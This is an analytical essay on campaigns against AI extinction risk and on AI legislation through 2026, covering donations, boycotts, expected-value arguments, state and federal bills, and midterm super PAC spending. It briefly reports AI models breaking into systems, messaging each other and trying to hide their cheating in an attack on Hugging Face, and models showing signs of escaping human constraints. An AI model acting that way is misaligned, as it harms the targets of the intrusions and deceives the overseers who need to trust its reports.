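Groups that want to slow AI are small enough for ordinary donations to be noticeable. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the group's costs at about £100,000 a year, so a gift of £100 covers nearly nine hours. lgonza argues that funding ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. About three British staff obtained ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months, or roughly 31 per staff member per year.

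That is an impressive rate of recruitment, but it is an assumption that the signatures lower the risk of extinction. lgonza acknowledges that it remains to be seen whether the support will lead to laws. Further spending may also win fewer signatures for the same money, since the most sympathetic politicians probably signed early.

A boycott works by costing a company money or embarrassing it. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly because of OpenAI's political ties rather than the risk of extinction. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention, so publicity may matter more than lost sales.

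A boycott of one AI company may do little to prevent extinction, because customers who switch to a competitor's chatbot only move money from one company in the AI race to another, and could reward the less careful of the two. A boycott of all frontier companies avoids that problem but asks much more of people who use AI at work. A boycott would also make more sense with a demand that a single company can meet, such as admitting outside inspectors, than with a demand for a worldwide halt.

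### Changing careers and leaving AI companies

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) announced that the charity would concentrate on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks. Wiblin calls switching to such work full-time "fantastic" but accepts that most people can't.

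The argument for changing careers is that an extra person usually contributes most to a problem few others are working on. No experiment backs this argument. A new hire's impact also depends on how much better they do the job than the person who would otherwise have taken it. If the runner-up would have done 90 per cent as well, the new hire adds only the remaining 10 per cent, plus or minus the effect of the runner-up working elsewhere instead.

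Some careers may also make matters worse. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the dangers from the start, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. People who enter the industry to make it safer therefore have reason to decide in advance what would make them leave.

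In a separate plea published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asks staff at frontier companies to reassess their work. The interviews give those who doubt they can change a company from inside some reason to leave, since employees described managers who listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. But companies may make departing staff choose between shares they have already earned and the freedom to criticise. They can also fill the vacancy, possibly with someone who worries less.

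Few resignations attract as much attention as Coxon's, but some people who left have built independent auditing organisations such as AVERI, which at least gives them a continuing role. One person who left planned to decide not to take part, quit, and more or less tell everyone, but had no idea what the fourth step would be.

### What one person's action might be worth

One person's email is unlikely to prevent a disaster, but campaigners can argue that even a very small chance of preventing a very large one may be worth a few minutes. This argument relies on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its value. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives a similar standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is.

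Take an email to a British lawmaker, and use lgonza's estimate to give it a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing a signature. Suppose that a strong international agreement would reduce the probability of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, such an agreement would save 80 million lives in expectation. The remaining question is how much one more signature raises the chance of an agreement:

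expected lives saved = (1 / 1,500) × rise in the chance of an agreement × 80,000,000

Nobody knows the middle number. The table's last column values each life at $5,000, roughly what it costs to save one through the charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates highest.

| Rise in the chance of an agreement per signature | Expected lives saved per email | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.3 | $27,000 |
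| 1 in 10 million | 0.0053 | $27 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000053 | 3 cents |

In the first row, writing the email is one of the best things a person could do that year. In the second, it is a good use of two minutes, and in the third, it is a waste of time. The result depends on a number that no evidence can check, so anyone can choose one that gives the answer they want.

The answer also depends on whether the campaign helps or harms. An agreement could raise the risk if it held back careful companies while careless ones went ahead. Someone who gives a campaign a 51 per cent chance of helping and a 49 per cent chance of doing equal harm should multiply every figure in the table by 0.02. Someone who thinks harm is slightly more likely than help should not send the email, because its expected effect is negative.

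Benthall objects that the stakes in such arguments can grow almost without limit, because extinction would also prevent every human life that could be lived before the sun dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the Earth alone could support 10 million billion future lives. Using that number instead of 8 billion raises the figure for the email in the bottom row from 3 cents to about $33,000. At that point the argument supports almost any action with the slightest chance of helping, including actions that contradict each other, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Benthall also points out that more ordinary harms are far more likely.

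It can still be reasonable to act on a small probability. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that a vote in the 2008 US presidential election had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, and many sensible people voted partly because the result mattered to everyone else. The expected-value argument is most useful for comparing actions that depend on the same unknowns. If a phone call is ten times as likely as an email to win a lawmaker's support, the call is the better choice in every row of the table.

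### Free riders and shifted responsibility

Survival is what economists call a public good, since people who did nothing to prevent extinction would benefit as much as those who gave up their jobs. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups therefore struggle to get their members to contribute, even when all of them want the same thing. In the table's most optimistic row, the email improves the sender's own chance of survival by less than one in a billion, so someone who cared only about themselves would leave the emailing to others.

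Free riding happens in practice. Before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to take part. Those who had underestimated the number became less likely to go. Groups that advertise how many thousands of people have already written may therefore discourage others from writing. But in the Facebook experiment, people became more likely to vote when they saw that their own friends had voted. Seeing friends act may encourage people, while seeing a large total may make them think they aren't needed.

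People do contribute to public goods, partly because they care about others and partly because taking part is rewarding in itself. ControlAI, for example, describes its chapters as "social, welcoming spaces". Groups also tell supporters that their efforts count. ControlAI promises that every message "makes a massive difference", and PauseAI calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered". Witte's model explains why campaigners make these claims, but the estimate of one signature per 1,000 or more emails does not support them. A supporter who believes the promise and then receives a form reply may well give up.

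Another objection is that such appeals make individuals responsible for a danger that companies create and governments allow. Critics of the oil industry make a similar complaint about BP, which helped popularise the personal carbon footprint in the 2000s. There is some evidence that small remedies can weaken support for large ones. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found in "Nudging out support for a carbon tax" (2019) that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could choose a mild measure to promote green energy instead.

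The carbon footprint objection applies less well to most requests about AI. Someone who writes to a senator is asking the government to control the companies, not trying to prevent extinction by changing personal habits. The objection applies better to boycotts and to any suggestion that people who fail to act will share the blame. It also has some force against Coxon's appeal to researchers, because a junior employee who refuses to start a training run risks a career, while the company can ask a colleague to do it. But a company cannot train a model if enough of its researchers refuse together, and those researchers have far more power over the outcome than members of the public who send emails.

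## From public alarm to policy attention

In the summer of 2026, US House committees approved 11 bills on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September, although dozens of members of Congress had spent the previous week calling for urgent action. Committee votes and calls for action do not change what AI companies can legally do.

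### Measuring attention and explaining its jumps

Political scientists measure policy attention by counting official actions such as hearings, bills, speeches and laws. The Comparative Agendas Project, which grew out of research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, sorts these actions into about 20 major topics so that researchers can track each topic's share of them over decades.

Some of these activities take little effort. A speech takes minutes, and one member of Congress can introduce a bill alone. Members introduced more than 15,000 bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law. A hearing takes up scarce committee time and a summit takes months of diplomats' work, but neither binds a company. Most counts also cover AI as a whole. Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21 per cent in 2024,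 but a mention in a debate about AI in schools would count the same as one in a debate about extinction.

Policy attention tends to come in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. He described three mostly independent streams: problems, which come to notice through statistics or disasters; proposals, which specialists work on, often for years, whether or not anyone wants them yet; and politics, which shifts with elections and the national mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, which may close within weeks, and people with a proposal ready attach it to whatever problem is getting attention.

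On this account, a warning can make a problem prominent, but it achieves little unless somebody already has a workable bill and enough votes. Kingdon's interviews are also a reason not to assume that headlines drive policy, since interviewees treated the media as important in only 26 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for interest groups.

### Hearings and a summit in 2023

Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, eight weeks after the letter calling for a six-month pause and two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". The release of ChatGPT six months earlier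 is enough to explain that hearing. The extinction warning had a clearer influence later in the year. In July the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, and in December one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine private forums on AI was about "doomsday scenarios". Congress passed no law on frontier AI as a result.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Biden's interest in AI had many sources, including a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

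The best evidence that the 2023 statement influenced a government comes from Britain. Within days of its release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government was looking "very carefully" at reports of existential risk, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. In a speech the week before the summit, he quoted the statement but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

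Sunak had also met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis six days before the statement came out, so the companies may have persuaded him directly rather than through public alarm. He also wanted Britain to lead in technology, and might have held an AI summit anyway. The statement probably had more influence on what the summit was about than on whether it happened.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no binding limits. The more durable result was the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. Later summits moved away from the subject of catastrophic harm, as their names suggest. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later.

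### A vetoed bill and its narrower successor

California came closest to putting the 2023 warnings into law. Under State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

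Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. SB 53 omits the strongest remedies that SB 1047's supporters wanted, but it covers the danger they feared, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

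The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had them remove the ban. Starting in January 2027, the amended act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which according to the law firm Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

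Meanwhile, opponents of state AI regulation tried to block it at the federal level. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz championed in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who forced the vote, was worried about children and about artists whose voices AI can copy, and many governors wanted to keep their states' powers. The extinction warning therefore had little to do with the biggest defeat for opponents of AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

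The next attempts offered safety rules in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's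 size.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more drastic bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in either of two ways:

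- an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so
- an AI system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which would require them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk.

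The first definition covers more than the bill's name suggests, since a system that only matches people across many tasks would count as AGI. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

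Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection has force. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models tried to hide their cheating. That looks a lot like deceiving humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but the precursor list is so broad that much would depend on how the new department read it. A supporter could reply that if current models already deceive people, that is a reason to act now.

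Even some campaigners were cautious. The chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call in September that he wanted "a more measured approach". Two months later, however, the Alliance joined the lawsuit that seeks to freeze frontier development. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write safety guidelines for AI agents. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary.

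### From momentum to standstill in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post appeared five days after the Sanders announcement. Within about two days, Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Cruz also pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and that Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes members of both parties proposing responses ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a committee on AI.

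The House was due to meet for only four more days before the midterm elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, partly to spare their own staff from having to learn about the subject.

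The Senate came closer to acting. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the proposal would also have let the secretary send government auditors to test models. Another provision would have blocked states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

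By 16 September, Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the election, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, veterans of the 2023 hearings, were still pressing for a vote on their own bill. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said he was frustrated (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

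Trump's opposition gave senators little reason to take political risks to agree on a bill he might veto. He said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. His priority was staying ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports. He soon called the fears a "sick conspiracy" and wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to The News International's *Trump says AI fears are a 'sick conspiracy'* (2026). Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). But Thune, the most powerful Republican in the Senate, disagreed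 with Trump in public, saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was one on the electricity costs of AI, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) calls "relatively toothless". The focus on power bills, a problem voters already have, fits the polls on their priorities.

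Britain had a smaller burst of attention. Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and that a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Many British lawmakers already supported ControlAI's campaign for binding rules. In July 2024 the Labour government had promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

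### What broad and narrow demands have won

| Measure | Main demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Shutdown capability, audits, liability for catastrophes | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Law, from January 2027 |
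| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Annual independent audits | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House, 2026 | Audits, incident reports, one national standard | Not on the House floor by 17 September |
| Senate draft, 2026 | Duty of care, government testing | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence | No vote before the midterms |

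The three state laws are all narrow, and no American government has enacted a pause or a ban. As with the open letters, the demands that burden companies least would probably win more often however campaigners argued for them, so these outcomes do not show that talk of extinction fails or that talk of transparency works. A fair test of the framing would compare the same demand with and without the extinction warning, and no legislature has provided that comparison.

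The broad demands may also have helped the narrow ones. The senator who wrote SB 1047 also wrote SB 53, which drew on a review that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed the earlier bill. Without the failed bill, California might have no frontier AI law. But a narrow demand isn't sufficient either. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require little more than the states already do and had support in both parties, and it still had not reached the floor.

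The narrow laws are also a modest gain to someone who expects extinction. Under them, the public would learn sooner that a model had escaped, and companies might be more careful, but none of the laws lets a state stop a company from building superintelligence.

### Europe and China

The European Union has gone further than the United States, and it began before the public alarm. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Negotiators later added duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control as one of four risks every such developer must assess.

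European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a major speech in September 2023, more than two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The warnings may have strengthened the Act's rules for large models, but they did not put it on the agenda. Europe also had fewer frontier companies that could lobby against the law or be harmed by it. According to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026), the EU responded to the new wave of warnings in September 2026 by calling for global rules.

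In China, officials can take up the subject without elections or a public campaign. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

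The essay shows only that the issue has received attention, and the promised legislation is not yet law, so neither shows that China would accept a pause. But both are evidence against the idea that its leadership has never considered the danger. A sceptic could answer that a country in second place has an obvious interest in persuading the country in first to slow down.

### The case for resisting the alarm

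The argument Trump uses most is that America could lose to China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the United Nations in September. If he is right about the stakes, even a few months' delay could be dangerous. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The argument is much weaker against reports and audits, which take some staff time but don't change training schedules. Thune said Congress could add guardrails without harming America's position in the race. People who cite the race as a reason to reject every rule need to show that a particular rule would slow companies enough to matter.

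Others emphasise the benefits that rules could delay. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, has long made this case. In "Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution" (2023), Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of its Center for Data Innovation argued that fear of a new technology climbs, peaks and then fades as people get used to it. They argued that lawmakers who act near the peak are therefore likely to write bad rules and put off real gains.

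September's rush of proposals does look like a peak. But the cycle describes how people feel about a technology, and some technologies that frightened people were in fact dangerous. The cost of delay is a more solid argument, and an invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose a one-year pause would delay medical advances that save a million lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it cost if it cut the probability of extinction by more than this:

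1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

People who agree entirely about the value of AI medicine can still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about whether it would make anyone safer. Someone who thinks a pause would cut existential risk by a whole percentage point will consider that worth the lives lost by delaying AI medicine, while someone who thinks it would only hand the lead to a less careful developer will see no benefit that could justify those deaths.

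### Whether alarm helps large firms write the rules

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, because it keeps competitors out. Bruce Yandle later added that such rules pass most easily when sincere moralists supply the public argument. He called these coalitions of industry and moralists "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. In AI policy, the researchers who fear human extinction would be the Baptists.

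Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that many Republicans in Congress were inclined to trust the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies, whose warnings they regarded as a money grab. Some evidence supports their suspicion, since at the 2023 hearing Altman proposed a federal agency to license powerful models, and licensing is a well-known barrier to new competitors.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise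 enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft fits the theory of capture well, because Anthropic had warned of disaster and then proposed lenient rules for itself, but the company may also have been guessing at what a Republican Congress would pass.

Other evidence weighs against regulatory capture. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, the toughest bill to reach a governor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so small competitors bear little of the cost, the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The companies most clearly share an interest in replacing many state laws with one national standard, which would save them trouble whether or not they believe in the danger. Lawmakers who worry about capture therefore have the most reason to scrutinize clauses that override state laws.

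### Money in the 2026 midterms

The industry was also divided in the midterm elections. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

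Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters punish politicians who regulate AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

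After that, the networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the money for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny, its main findings from late October were that only 5 per cent of direct spending had gone to contested general-election races and that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

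Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look powerful. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates had won all 74 races they were favoured to win, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A lawmaker who sees only the 92 per cent figure will overestimate the danger of opposing such a group.

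In November, Leading the Future lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Two linked groups spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 competitive races with results by the next morning and found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine. Crypto groups supplied most of that money, so the count is weaker evidence about AI than the article's title suggests. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

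Many of those Republicans would have lost anyway, because Democrats won control of both chambers that night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with shaping key races. None of this shows that voters were thinking about extinction. Politicians may still conclude that industry money is less dangerous than they had feared, which would make it easier to pass AI rules of every kind.

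### What the warnings plausibly caused

The dates rule out some explanations for where these proposals came from. Coxon cannot have inspired the Sanders and Casar bill, because the sponsors announced it before he resigned. The senators' talks also began before his post, since a bill that was "gaining momentum" two days later must already have existed. The FRONTIER Act followed a draft from June, so it did not begin with the Hugging Face attack either. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were already waiting, and September's events drew attention to them.

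Officials' explanations mostly point to incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, cites break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and quotes messages that the OpenAI agents sent each other. In August, Casar had led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information about those incidents. Politicians' statements are imperfect evidence because they choose reasons that sound good, but these statements agree with the dates. The office also quotes the companies' past promises to stop if their models became unsafe, which suggests that years of warnings from the industry had supplied part of the argument.

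The evidence is stronger that Coxon's post prompted the burst of statements that followed it. Members named him, they spoke within days, and no new incident of similar size happened that week. The statements had not led to a federal law by the election.

In "Effects of Public Opinion on Policy" (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 large shifts in American opinion. Policy then moved in the same direction in 43 per cent of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22 per cent and did not change in 33 per cent. Some of the agreement must be coincidence or the result of leaders persuading the public. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012) that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and did so more often on issues the public noticed. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that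 organised business usually wins when voters aren't following the issue.

Frontier AI had most of the features that this research associates with inaction: large majorities for safety rules, few voters who ranked the issue highly, and well-funded opponents. Opposition to data centres, by contrast, was local and intense, and in November voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters could decide on data centres directly, but those who wanted safety tests for frontier models had to rely on a senator to raise the subject.

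The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test. Many Democrats told Solender in September that they would take up AI if they won. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. But if the new majority creates a select committee and holds hearings without sending him a bill, his veto power will not fully explain the lack of legislation.
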